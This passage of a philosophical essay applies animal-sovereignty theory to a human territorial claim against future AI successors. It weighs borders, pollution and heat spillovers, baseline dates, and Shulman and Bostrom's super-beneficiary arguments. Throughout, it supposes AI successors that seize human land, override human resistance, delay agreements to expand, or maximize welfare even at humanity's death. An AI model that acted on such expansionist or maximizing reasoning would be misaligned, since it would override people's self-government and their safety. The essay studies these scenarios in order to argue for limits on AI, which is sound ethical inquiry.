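People do forfeit some rights through wrongdoing, as a robber temporarily forfeits liberty. But making all of humanity forfeit self-government would punish newborn babies, and it would punish vegetarians in Gujarat for slaughterhouses in Texas. It would also go far beyond what people have considered a just response to terrible crimes. The Allies took over the government of Germany in 1945, and by 1949 West Germans were electing their own parliament again. The Allies treated German self-government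 as suspended, to be restored once it was safe.

Donaldson and Kymlicka are better read as accusing humans of inconsistency. The "urgent remedy" they ask for is that humans share political power with animals and give up their claims to many wild areas. They don't propose that anyone rule humans. In a 2015 exchange that Milburn quotes, they call it hypocritical to deny orcas sovereignty for killing other species while humans, who kill billions of animals a year by choice, keep theirs. They mean this argument to raise the orcas' standing without lowering anyone else's.

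An inconsistent claim can still be true, as when a thief says that stealing is wrong. If people need their places in the way the sovereignty model requires, they need them however they treat wolves. But a government that clears a rainforest because its animals are not clever enough to own it has accepted the principle that would let an AI successor clear Paris. Humans cannot use the sovereignty argument while acting on that principle, and a successor would have good reason to doubt their sincerity.

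Humans can also change. Milburn, following Ladwig, counts this capacity for moral learning as the main reason not to call human states failed. Donaldson and Kymlicka write that if people could never stop their violence against cows, then humans would be the ones incapable of politics. They do not believe this, but a successor might want evidence. A century in which humans stopped taking wild land would be good evidence that they can change, while clearing the rest of it would count against them.

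Even if a sovereign does not forfeit its sovereignty by doing wrong, the wrong may give outsiders a reason to act. Milburn's exemption for wolves does not cover humans, because humans know what they are doing. Outsiders therefore have a reason to interfere when humans in another state kill animals. An AI successor that accepted animal rights would have the same reason to close human slaughterhouses.

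Donaldson and Kymlicka's questions lead to a mixed answer about whether a more capable AI should stop humans from killing animals for food. The killing is deliberate and, in rich countries at least, unnecessary. Most humans would resist the intervention, though the animals presumably would not. Eating meat is part of daily life almost everywhere, and when a wrong is embedded in that way Donaldson and Kymlicka prefer reform from within, partly because force would do so much damage. An AI that could supply equally good food without killing animals might do very little damage. Many people would still call it conquest if the AI closed the slaughterhouses, even if it left human parliaments and borders alone. On Donaldson and Kymlicka's view of animal rights, however, self-government never included a right to kill animals for food when people had something else to eat.

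## Drawing the boundary and what may cross it

Outsiders can respect a community's land only if they know where it ends. Donaldson and Kymlicka first drew the line for wild animals at the edge of what humans had already developed. In their 2013 reply to Cochrane and Horta, they write that humans must learn to "live smarter and better on the sites we already occupy". Little of the land beyond those sites is pristine, but it doesn't have to be. Animals can still live in many places there with limited human impact, and those places are their territory.

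### Animals that ignore the line

Cochrane objects that wild animals don't know about borders and will keep crossing them. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that animals move in predictable ways. A large predator keeps to a territory big enough to feed it. Wildebeest follow the same routes through the wet and dry seasons. Flying squirrels nest together to survive the cold, so they need a habitat that can feed a group large enough to keep warm. Governments already use such evidence to plan conservation. Ecologists can therefore map a region that contains many such groups, and draw its edge where the watershed ends or where temperature, altitude or rainfall changes.

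This shows that humans can draw a sensible line, though not that animals will respect it. The model doesn't need them to, because the border restrains humans, who can read a map. A wolf that wanders into a suburb breaks no agreement. If humans held the territory, the border would restrain the AI successor. The AI could know exactly where every boundary runs, so it could not excuse its own trespass by pointing to a child who had strayed into its solar field.

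Bradshaw, the law professor who wants animals to own land, told the environmental news site The Revelator that many species mark and defend territory with scents, calls and displays, and often settle disputes by posturing instead of fighting.

Cochrane's stronger objection concerns species that spread. Crowding continually drives animals into land where others live, and some chimpanzee groups kill their neighbors and take over their range. If each region is sovereign, these are invasions, and humans might have to police them. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that people can redraw the borders, as they do between states. In Bradshaw's version, a trust holding land for animals could sell a place that no longer suited them and buy another. That works only while suitable land is for sale, and the trust could find none for a species that needs cold air and already lives at the top of the last cold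 mountain.

Humans would face the same problem if the sea flooded a river delta. A border that followed the old coastline would leave the delta's people with a claim to open water. Donaldson and Kymlicka adopt the philosopher Avery Kolers's definition of the right to place as an equal right to possess a particular place, which may or may not be where someone is now. Under this definition, the delta's people would lose their land but keep a right to some place where they could go on living as a community. An AI population with no home could claim the same right, though only to a place that others had not already filled.

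### Corridors and shared ground

Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that animals that migrate long distances will need partial and overlapping forms of sovereignty, and he pointed to mobility corridors and international commons as existing models. A corridor gives travelers the right to pass through without the right to rule the land on either side.

Herders have long had rights to cross borders. When Sweden and Denmark-Norway fixed their border in 1751, they added an agreement that let the Sami keep crossing it with their reindeer in spring and autumn. Countries today must also let foreign ships pass through their coastal waters as long as the ships do no harm.

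An AI successor could ask for similar access to human land, to lay a cable or fly cargo across it. Kant's account of hospitality suggests a limit: a stranger has a right to visit a foreign country but not to settle there, and the country may turn the stranger away unless doing so would destroy the stranger. Under this rule, a town could refuse a successor's cable if another route existed, and could refuse a new server farm in any case. Some governments go further and keep all outsiders away from isolated peoples.

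A right of passage can also grow into occupation. In 1903, Panama permanently granted the United States a ten-mile-wide strip for a canal, where the Americans could act as if they were sovereign. Panama did not get control of the canal until December 31, 1999. A successor's cable would need a service road, and the road might need guards, so any agreement should specify who polices the route and when the permission ends.

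Corridors also cross each other, and roads usually cause the problem. Papadopoulos argues that animals share jurisdiction over land with humans, so a road that cuts through it without accommodating them wrongs them. A road with enough underpasses might not. Similarly, Donaldson and Kymlicka write in *Scale Political* that when several peoples share land, no one group may enclose it as the basis of its own self-government, because the others need it for theirs.

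Bradshaw adds that a single plot already has layers with different holders. One person may own the surface, a mining company the minerals beneath it, and the state the water or the airspace. Humans and AI successors could divide a place this way, with people governing the surface and successors mining far below. These uses would sometimes conflict, for instance if the mine drained the town's wells. The people on the surface should then prevail, since they cannot live without the wells and the successors could mine elsewhere.

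### Pollution, heat and payment

A successor could ruin human land without entering it. Donaldson and Kymlicka want to end such spillovers for wild animals, and they also ask for compensation for direct and indirect harms, fair sharing of risks, and refuges for the many animals that human activity and buildings injure. A highway beside a forest, for example, endangers deer for the sake of drivers. To share that risk fairly, drivers would have to accept some of the burden, such as a lower speed limit.

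International law also limits harm that crosses borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. An international tribunal ordered Canada to pay damages, and ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes to another state's territory. A successor AI that emptied an aquifer it shared with humans, or poisoned a river upstream of them, would break the same principle.

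The weaker party may still have no court that can hear its complaint. The Revelator describes a lawsuit that the White Earth Band of Ojibwe brought against Minnesota on behalf of wild rice, whose rights tribal law had recognized in 2018. The state had let the pipeline company Enbridge divert billions of gallons of groundwater. In 2022 the tribe's appeals court dismissed the case because outsiders had taken the water outside the reservation, where the tribal court had no jurisdiction. Humans would need an agreement with AI successors that covered harm to human territory wherever it originated.

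Heat would be the hardest spillover to contain, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. Humans use about 2 × 10¹³ watts from all sources. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that human activity was heating the Earth by about 2.7 watts per square meter in 2019, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ watts over the whole surface. AI systems running fusion reactors at 70 times today's human energy use would therefore add about the same amount of heating, even without carbon emissions. A human claim to a livable climate would have to include a cap on the energy that AI systems released on Earth, wherever they put the reactors.

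Compensation suits accidents better than deliberate harm. If payment always made an intrusion acceptable, a rich AI successor could cross any border and treat the damages as a fee. Humans should therefore want a rule against intrusion as well as compensation. Donaldson and Kymlicka ask for both on behalf of wild animals, so under their proposal a company that drains a marsh cannot settle the matter by paying.

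### Giving land back

In the essay on their 2025 book, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that humans should not only stop expanding but also withdraw their territorial claims from many of the remote places where wild animals live, such as deserts, high mountains and boreal forests. They argue that humans should then enlarge and connect these areas, partly as restitution.

Withdrawing a claim would often change little in practice, since few people live in these places. Governments have some legal precedents to build on. In 2014, New Zealand made Te Urewera, a forest and former national park, a legal person that owns itself. Connecting the areas would be harder, because the land between two forests is usually somebody's farm.

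The two demands rely on different dates. A halt would leave humans whatever they hold when it begins, including Chicago and the wheat fields of Kansas. Restitution would return what humans took before then, but it could not sensibly return everything, because the people of Chicago need their city now, whatever their ancestors did to the animals of the prairie. In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly argued that changes in circumstances can make it just for later occupants to keep land that their predecessors unjustly took from Indigenous peoples.

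### The date that fixes the human claim

An AI successor could use that argument against humans, so the date of a human claim matters a great deal. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometers, roughly a third of the Earth's land, and towns and cities add a little more. If successors took 2 percent of the remaining farmland every year for 20 years before agreeing to respect human territory, humans would have about 32 million square kilometers of it left.

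If the baseline were the end of 2026, the successors would have to return 16 million square kilometers that belonged to humans. They would owe nothing if it were the day of the agreement, and they would have a reason to delay, since they would gain more land each year they put the agreement off.

A rule against further expansion has to include a date, or the boundary moves outward with every violation. In 2011, Donaldson and Kymlicka called for an end to human expansion, and humans have cleared a great deal of forest since. Anyone who calls for the same halt today without naming a year concedes all the land cleared in between.

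Time would also weaken the human claim, because the claim rests on need. Families driven out of Iowa would need it at first, but their grandchildren, born in Ontario, might not. Successors could then argue, following Waldron, that circumstances had changed.

As Cochrane reports it, *Zoopolis* lets a city try to keep liminal animals from moving in, but requires it to let them stay once they have settled. A successor that occupied farmland after humans had published a boundary could not reasonably expect the same indulgence, because it would know that humans objected, whereas a raccoon that settles in an attic does not. This is the best argument for fixing the date in advance.

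The end of 2026 is a good date because no AI system has yet taken territory for itself and governments have detailed maps of who lives where. It is also suspiciously convenient for humans, who would be proposing that everybody keep what they hold just after their own long expansion and just before anyone more capable could begin one. The proposal is fairer if it settles only the border between humans and AI successors. Humans could still owe land to wild animals based on an earlier date, and a successor could fairly press them to return it.

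A baseline should fix who governs a place, not who owns each field or lives in each house. People could still sell farms to AI buyers, and the farms would remain under human law. The baseline also shouldn't require human life to stay as it is. Cochrane objects that the sovereignty model assumes wild animal communities are worth preserving in their present form, although many of their animals would gain from change. A fixed border avoids that objection if the people inside it may change whatever they like.

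It would limit growth, however. Humans who accepted the 2026 line would have to live within it, or bargain for more.

### What the claim covers

A territorial claim based on people's need for particular places to live in their own way extends easily to some resources and hardly at all to others.

| Resource | Does the claim cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Towns, cities and farmland | Yes | People live there and live from it |
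| The air, water and sunlight those places need | Yes | The places would be uninhabitable without them |
| Coastal fishing grounds | Yes, where communities live from them | A fishing village depends on its waters |
| The high seas | Disputed | Nobody lives there, but whales and fish do |
| Antarctica and the Arctic ice | Disputed | Few or no people live there, but melting ice would flood those who live elsewhere |
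| Deep minerals | Disputed | People may govern the land above without needing what lies below |
| Land that humans took from wild animals | Disputed | Both the people there now and the animals may need it |
| The Moon, other planets and asteroids | Apparently not | Nobody lives there or depends on them |
| Sunlight that misses the Earth | Apparently not | Nobody depends on it |

Legal claims to the sea can extend far beyond need. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls the fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and no state may claim the high seas beyond. Donaldson and Kymlicka regard calling those waters a "global commons" as one way humans have annexed animal territory. On their model, whales have a better claim to the mid-Atlantic than humans or AI successors do. A successor that covered it with floating machines would wrong the whales first,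 and also any people whose food or weather depended on it.

For the polar regions, Carleton (2025), in *International Law of Abeyance*, proposes that land not dominated by human activity should have no owner. That would keep successors from owning Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 already partly limits ownership by states, since it suspends seven countries' claims. But Carleton would extend the proposal to the far north, and treats Indigenous rights there as irrelevant while species are in danger. If territorial claims rest on need, the Inuit who hunt on the sea ice have one of the strongest claims on Earth.

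Humans can have a say in what happens to Antarctica without owning it. Its ice holds enough water to raise the world's seas by about 58 meters. A successor AI that melted it to cool its machines would flood Shanghai and most of the Netherlands, and the rule on spillovers forbids this no matter who owns the ice.

Minerals are a harder case. A successor might tunnel in from outside and remove copper from five kilometers beneath a town without anyone noticing. The residents would lose nothing they need to live, but they would lose the chance to decide what happens in their own territory, and their descendants might want the copper. States claim everything under their soil, and the UN General Assembly endorsed that claim in 1962 as "permanent sovereignty over natural resources", but an argument from need alone only partly supports it.

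Land that humans took from animals is disputed between the two, but that does not make it available to anyone else. If a rancher cleared a piece of the Amazon last year, an AI successor might have grounds to make the rancher leave so that the forest could grow back, but it would have no grounds to build there.

### How little of the Sun the claim reaches

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disk with a radius of 6,371 kilometers and an area of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square meters. Sunlight at this distance carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, so the Earth intercepts roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions, so the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun gives off as much energy in a seventieth of a second as reaches the Earth in a year.

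Humans have a claim to nearly all of the small share of the sun's light that reaches Earth, even though they occupy only a third of its land. The sunlight that falls on the Sahara and the Pacific drives the winds and rain that farms elsewhere need. If a successor AI shaded the oceans, it would change the harvest in India.

Machines that gathered energy closer to the Sun could also put the Earth in shadow. English law has long dealt with a smaller version of this problem. An owner whose windows have had daylight for 20 years can usually stop a neighbor from building a wall that blocks it. This "right to light" covers only the light that reaches the windows.

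A successor would lose very little power by leaving the Earth its light. If its collectors were spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, then at any moment the light on its way to the Earth would pass through a patch covering about one part in 70,000 of that sphere. Collectors could turn edge-on as they crossed the patch, and the successor would lose only that fraction of its power. That is still about 30,000 times as much light as the Earth receives, because most of the light passing through the patch is going elsewhere.

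### Occupied places and unowned resources

The right to place rests on dependence. It does not entitle humans to Jupiter or to the sunlight that misses the Earth, because nobody depends on either. If people built a town on Mars, the right would cover the town and its air and water, but not the rest of the planet.

Donaldson and Kymlicka illustrate the difference with a Spanish hogfish on the Belize barrier reef. A right to roam a universal commons is meaningless to this fish because its life depends on the reef. They argue that it needs a secure place more than a share of everything. Its dependence gives it a strong claim to that reef but no claim to any other.

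Humans who wanted a share of unowned resources would need a theory of how to divide them. Locke's theory requires anyone who takes a resource to leave enough and as good for others, and a successor that enclosed the whole Sun would plainly break that condition. Robert Nozick weakened the condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), so that taking something is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use. On that version humans might get nothing, because they cannot use most of the Sun's light and would be no worse off without it.

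Other theories give everyone a share from the start. Hillel Steiner holds that each person is entitled to an equal portion of the value of the world's natural resources, so those who take more owe the rest a payment. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that societies would agree to redistribute resources if they did not know which ones they would have. Risse, in work on global justice before his writing on AI, defends the more modest view that humanity owns the Earth in common and each person may use enough of it to meet basic needs.

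These theories concern the Earth, and applying them to the Sun would be a large step. Dividing the Sun's output equally among the 8.3 billion people alive would give each about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Counting digital minds too could make each person's share far smaller.

Terrestrial cosmopolitanism, as Kolers calls it, holds that everyone has an equal claim to the whole Earth, so no group may exclude others from its territory. A theory like this may also weaken humans' claim to the land they occupy, because anyone who used it to claim part of the Sun would have to let successors use it to claim part of Norway.

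Humans could try to hold both views, claiming a right to place for occupied land and equal shares of what nobody occupies. One reason to treat the two differently is that almost anyone who wants iron from an asteroid could use another asteroid instead, whereas people who live in a valley cannot replace it with another valley of equal value. But a successor could fairly ask why those who arrived first should keep their places and also share equally in everything else.

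Humans could answer by counting the Earth against their share, keeping it and taking that much less of the rest. If the Sun's output were divided equally among humans alone, they would give up very little, because all the sunlight that reaches the Earth amounts to less than four people's portions.

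## Weighing the claim against a better use of the land

A boundary marks where human land ends, but it gives AI successors no reason to stop there if they could do far more with the land than humans do. The better-use argument holds that land may pass to whoever can make more of it. This is the hardest objection to a human territorial claim because AI successors might be the better users.

### Locke on waste land

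In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke starts from the idea that the Earth belongs to mankind in common. A man gains title to a piece of it by working it, without anyone's consent, but he may keep only what he can use. If grass rots inside his fence, the land counts as waste and someone else may have it.

Locke argues that enclosing land helps everybody. A farmer who gets as much from ten enclosed acres as he could from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. Locke values the yearly yield of an English acre of wheat at £5, and what an Indian gets from an equally fertile acre in America at less than a thousandth of that. He adds that the king of a large American territory eats, lodges and dresses worse than a day laborer in England.

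The remark about the king makes dispossession look like a favor. An AI successor could make the same argument more convincingly, because in an economy run by successors, an ordinary person might live better than a billionaire does now.

These arguments do not entitle a good farmer to take a field that a bad one has already worked. Locke also defends the English commons, which the law reserves for a parish or the country, and the borders that states have agreed on. He excludes much of America from these protections because, in his account, the people there do not use money and have more land than they can use, so great tracts "lie waste".

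That exception was very useful to colonists. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in 1758 that Europeans could lawfully settle land that hunting peoples did not constantly use. The factual premise was also often wrong. Many Native peoples of the eastern seaboard grew maize, beans and squash, and the Plymouth settlers survived partly by learning to plant Native corn.

AI successors that kept to Locke's rules would find little to take in Iowa, where farmers have plowed most of the land. They might claim forests and parks, and the agreements that settle human borders would not bind them, because they were not party to them. They could also raise the standard of use. If the test were capturing energy, Iowa's farmland would count as waste, because a cornfield stores well under 1 percent of a year's sunlight in its grain, while a solar panel turns about 20 percent of the light that reaches it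 into electricity.

Kolers (2017), in *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights*, concludes that the Lockean "efficiency view" does not answer the question of who owns a territory. The example of Iowa suggests that this is because efficiency ranks the possible users of a place, and new technology changes the ranking, so ownership would have to change with it.

A milder argument similar to Locke's appears in debates about immigration. *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration* defends the view that outsiders' claims to enter a country depend partly on whether its people use a proportionate share of natural resources and space. The wealth a society has built up does not count. Among humans this is a moderate proposal, but AI successors could strengthen their claim to enter by copying themselves until every human country looked nearly empty by comparison.

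### Weighing interests in land

Cochrane would compare everyone's interests in a place, not only what each could produce there. On this view, universal rights are "abstract and prima facie". A gazelle's right to life is abstract because it does not yet specify what anyone must do, and prima facie because strong enough reasons can override it. Humans work out what they owe the gazelle by considering everything at stake, including the cheetah's hunger and the burden of intervening, and usually they will not owe it protection from cheetahs.

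Cochrane holds that every sentient animal has a right to live somewhere safe and secure, and that its particular interests determine whether that means a house, a protected forest or a tract of wilderness.

Donaldson and Kymlicka classify Cochrane's view as terrestrial cosmopolitanism, which gives everyone an equal claim to the whole Earth. Cochrane's essay does not use the label, and it defends secure residency more than a freedom to roam. But a community's hold on its land would still depend on how its claim weighed against a better use of that land.

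Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that both sides of the debate over open borders think outsiders' interests matter, but disagree about which interests deserve protection. An individual's interest in going anywhere requires open borders, while a community's interest in governing itself on its own land requires some control over who comes in. Donaldson and Kymlicka put the community's interest first, so its right to place prevents outsiders from taking the land by showing that they would gain more than its people would lose.

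Their main objection to weighing is that it favors the strong. They call terrestrial cosmopolitanism "suspiciously convenient" for humans now, as it was for seafaring Europeans earlier. Adam (2022), in *Justice, Colonialism, and the State*, likewise finds that the most popular arguments for open borders parallel those once used to justify settler colonialism.

The parallel does not show that the arguments for open borders are bad, because a refugee who lives under the host country's laws is very different from a settler who brings a government and an army. Cochrane could also reply that the colonists never weighed interests honestly, and that doing so would have ruled out most of what they did.

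Still, weighing is likely to go badly for the weaker side. The stronger side usually does the weighing, and it can consider one piece of land at a time. Each valley might look like a small loss beside a large gain, and a people could lose its whole country in a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable.

Caring equally about everyone is compatible with letting communities control their own territory. Kolers (2002), in *The territorial state in cosmopolitan justice*, argues that cosmopolitans have worried about wrongful exclusion and overlooked wrongful inclusion, as when poor states cannot keep powerful governments and institutions out of their decisions. Kolers concludes that cosmopolitanism, properly understood, requires small-scale territorial self-determination. Donaldson and Kymlicka favor a similar idea, "rooted cosmopolitanism", which holds that all people matter equally and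 that belonging to a community that controls its territory is one of the things that matter to them.

Sovereignty suits humans facing AI successors because the power to keep others out is worth most to the weaker side. A village in the path of a successor's expansion could lose everything, while the successor would hardly notice if the villagers moved onto its land.

But the objection that weighing favors the strong is partly a charge of bias, and an AI successor might not be biased. Humans might lose their claim to the land even if the AI counted their interests exactly as it counted its own.

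### Beings that gain more from the same land

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) say they think engineers could build a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea comes from Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible.

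They describe several ways to do it. The energy that keeps one person alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind could also run fast enough to live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

Its pleasures might be stronger, too. Humans evolved to feel pains that are more intense than their pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could build minds whose desires are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

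These routes are largely independent, so ruling out one would not rule out the rest. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a fair objection to another route, the ease of copying software. Copying increases the number of digital minds, but a billion minds that each needed as many resources as a human would get no more out of a hectare than humans do. The paper also doubts that one mind's strongest pleasure can be more intense than another's. Neither objection applies to minds that need few resources or run fast.

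Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian standpoint, humans should hand everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They argue that more ordinary principles also lead to trouble. For example, if a government pays every citizen, human or digital, the same basic income and digital citizens multiply quickly, the payment has to fall until humans cannot live on it.

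The critique's reply is that humans could receive more than digital minds, just as governments already pay disabled people more because they need more, and few call this unfair. This works until the money runs out, and a digital population that can double in a day would exhaust any budget unless the government also limited copying.

A right to place would keep humans out of this competition. The basic income is divided among the members of one society, so each new member reduces everyone else's share, whereas a separate people's territory does not shrink when its neighbors have more children. Humans who shared a society with AI would therefore be much more exposed to super-beneficiaries than humans who lived as a separate people.

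Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether humans could favor their own kind, as states favor their own citizens. They warn that people once defended the oppression of other groups in similar terms. The sovereignty model does not rely on this favoritism, because it gives the same right to wolves and would give it to a community of digital minds whose way of life depended on a particular place.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise in which humans receive 0.01 percent of resources and the rest goes to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do. A utilitarian would find this split 99.99 percent as good as the best outcome, in which super-beneficiaries receive everything. Humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich.

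The 90 percent figure is a guess. According to the critique, it seems to depend on the assumption that extra resources do little for people who are already very rich. The critique adds that Bostrom had elsewhere doubted this, since future technology might offer humans new ways to live better that require a lot of resources. Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several minimum shares, which they find plausible to different degrees. The most plausible is a fantastically good life for everyone, and the boldest is that present-day humanity should control perhaps 10 percent of all accessible resources.

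However, the compromise would satisfy the sovereignty model only if the human share included the places where people already live. Successors could otherwise give humans 0.01 percent of all resources as a luxurious space station and build over a country such as Portugal.

### What the claim costs

Suppose a world has 10,000 equal units of resources and humans hold one of them. Each unit produces 1 point of welfare if humans hold it and 1,000 if digital minds do. If the digital minds leave humans alone, total welfare is 9,999 × 1,000 + 1 = 9,999,001. If they take the last unit, it is 10,000,000. If the world instead has only ten units and humans hold nine, total welfare is 1,009 if the digital minds leave humans alone and 10,000 if they take all nine.

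| World | Welfare if humans keep their land | Welfare if digital minds take it | Loss from respecting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units, humans hold 1 | 9,999,001 | 10,000,000 | about 0.01% |
| 10 units, humans hold 9 | 1,009 | 10,000 | about 90% |

If humans hold a fraction *h* of the resources and digital minds get *r* times as much welfare from each unit, the fraction of possible welfare lost is *h* × (1 − 1/*r*). This never exceeds *h*, however large *r* becomes. Even if digital minds became a million times as efficient as humans, the loss in the large world would still round to 0.01 percent. Once *r* is large, the loss depends almost entirely on the share of resources humans hold.

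A welfare maximizer would take the human land in both worlds. It would do so even where the gain is a small percentage of total welfare, because the gain is still 999 units. It would take the land even if the humans died as a result, unless they were still useful.

Someone who believes in a right to place would leave humans alone in the large world without comparing how much each side would benefit from the land. In the small world, this person would ask whether humans needed all nine units and whether the digital minds could live on one. Everyone has an equal right to some place, so humans might have to give up part of their land, but not merely because digital minds would enjoy it more.

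A compromiser would also leave humans alone in the large world, where their one unit is the 0.01 percent in Shulman and Bostrom's proposal. But the compromise looks generous only when there is a great deal to divide. In the small world, the same formula would leave humans a thousandth of a unit instead of nine. An even split of the ten units would take 44 percent of what humans held and still give up half of the possible welfare, so neither side would get close to what it wanted.

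The actual world could resemble either case, depending on whether the successors could use resources beyond the Earth. If they could use all of the Sun's light, they would hardly miss the fraction that reaches the Earth, but if they could not leave the Earth, they would face a planet on which humans claim nearly all the land.

Honoring the human claim would therefore limit successors most while they were new and confined to the Earth, and hardly at all later. Successors willing to wait could have nearly everything without taking anyone's home. Bostrom and Shulman observe that utilitarians who count all well-being equally do not care where or when it occurs, and that most future resources lie in space. A strict maximizer would still object to waiting, because idle resources produce no welfare.

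### Outsiders in dire need

Outsiders who need land to survive have a much stronger case for using it than outsiders who could put it to better use. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's locked cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think the hiker may do this and should pay for the furniture afterward. Few think the hiker may stay permanently, or break in because the cabin would be more useful as a hotel.

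Kant's rule of hospitality makes a similar exception for strangers whose lives depend on entry. Huber (2017), in *Cosmopolitanism for Earth dwellers*, traces Kant's "right to be somewhere" to the fact that embodied agents have to live together on a limited surface, a relation that does not depend on anyone owning property. A being with a body has to be somewhere, so if others already occupy every place, they cannot all turn it away.

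Digital minds also need space and power for the hardware they run on. If a population of them would perish without more of either, humans with plenty to spare should help. The hiker's case suggests that this help should last only as long as the emergency, cover only what the digital minds need to survive, and leave the land under human government. Selling them electricity might be enough.

Without such limits, the exception could apply so often that the right would protect almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies would keep making digital minds until the minds earned barely enough to cover their running costs, and that the minds' claims to help would then be practically unlimited. A successor could make a billion copies of itself and then ask for human land to keep them alive.

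The copies would be no more to blame for this than children are for having reckless parents. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal for limiting reproduction would put the burden on whoever made the copies. They imagine humans who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, and suggest that a society might require such parents to post a bond before creating children. Similarly, a successor might have to show that it had room for its copies before making them.

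Pausing digital minds would also ease the competition for land. A digital mind in storage needs almost no power, and someone could restart it years later when there was room. Humans cannot wait out a famine that way. If pausing did a digital mind no harm, its need for land would be less urgent than that of a person facing eviction.

The hardest case is when both sides need the same place and neither caused the shortage. The right to place then favors the people already there, since its purpose is to protect communities from being displaced. That is difficult to defend to a larger population that would die as a result. Donaldson and Kymlicka require wealthy societies to live within their means, so humans would at least have to give up cattle pasture they could do without before refusing anyone a place to survive.

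### Successors that may feel nothing

The better-use argument assumes that AI successors would have welfare. Whether any AI system can have it is still in dispute in December 2026.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that consciousness depends on the kind of computation a system carries out, not on what the system is made of, so a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also point out that engineers can already train software agents that control virtual bodies. Such an agent, if given a virtual sense of injury, might protect a hurt limb and seek out simulated painkillers, which are behaviors that researchers use as evidence of pain in animals. Bostrom and Shulman still say it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree.

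By contrast, some biological theories of consciousness seem to imply that nothing without living neurons is conscious. If one of them is right, a successor could run the world's economy without being conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, are also cautious about evidence from behavior. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board, presumably without feeling anything. They report wide disagreement over what consciousness is and how to test for it, and take no side on whether humans should rank lower as a result.

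Shulman and Bostrom argue that if satisfied preferences count as welfare, a system might have welfare even if nobody could show that it was conscious. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that an AI system could be a person without feeling anything, a successor could have rights without having any welfare to add to the total.

If successors had no welfare and no rights, taking land for them would be pointless unless some human gained from it. Humans might well gain, for instance if AIs in a data center on one town's land designed drugs for everyone else. The better-use argument would then rest on other people's interests, and the town could answer it with the same right to place.

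Doubt about AI welfare gives humans only limited protection. In the example above, a maximizer who thought there was only a 1 percent chance that digital minds had welfare would still expect ten times as much welfare from a unit used by digital minds as from one used by humans. It would leave humans alone only if it thought the chance was below one in a thousand.

Someone who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would instead consider the possibility that successors take everything and turn out to feel nothing. The world would then contain no well-being except that of any other surviving animals. Leaving humans their one unit would guard against this, but it would reduce the possible total by 0.01 percent in the large world and 90 percent in the small one.

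Humans would be unwise to rest their territorial claim on the hope that AI feels nothing. The evidence might go against them, and people have often found it convenient to deny that those whose labor they wanted could suffer. The sovereignty model does not need this premise, because it bases the claim on people's own need for the place. Humans could accept that AI successors were conscious and happier than any person has ever been, and still ask them to leave the town alone.

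### Beings with higher moral status

A successor might also matter more than a human, regardless of its welfare. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient. On Shelly Kagan's view, which they cite, the same amount of suffering matters more in a being with higher moral status, so a super-patient's headache could outweigh a human's broken leg.

*Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways this could come about. A being might have far more of whatever gives humans their standing, such as reason or the capacity for joy. It might have some valuable capacity that humans cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be impossible to count, like a mind that splits into a hundred copies and then merges, so that it would be unclear whether it deserved the consideration due to one person or to a hundred.

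The usual reply is that moral status has a threshold, and everyone above it counts equally. People do not think someone with stronger emotions or a sharper mind matters more than a calm or slow neighbor. On this view, a superhuman being would be humans' equal. *Superhuman Moral Standing* allows that a large enough difference might still amount to a difference in kind, and humans who rank themselves above dogs are poorly placed to rule that out.

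The sovereignty model can survive even if the threshold reply fails. Many people believe that a human matters more than a deer, and some of them also believe that a developer has no right to clear the deer's forest for a golf course. Anyone who holds both beliefs accepts that higher status does not by itself give a right to the land of those with lower status. The same person could ask a super-patient to respect a human town without denying the super-patient's higher status.

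Higher status might still matter in an emergency. People who would save a child before a deer in a flood would have to accept that a super-patient might come before a human if only one could survive. Humans therefore have reason to keep the exception for dire need narrow and to think hard before creating super-patients. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own.

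### Whether the model refutes the better-use argument

Donaldson and Kymlicka have a strong case against letting an interested party weigh its own gains from taking land, and it does not depend on any theory of rights. Even a utilitarian can see that colonists judged badly when they decided for themselves whether they could make better use of someone else's land, and that a fixed rule against taking it would have prevented enormous suffering. The same reasoning applies to an AI successor whose judgment humans cannot check.

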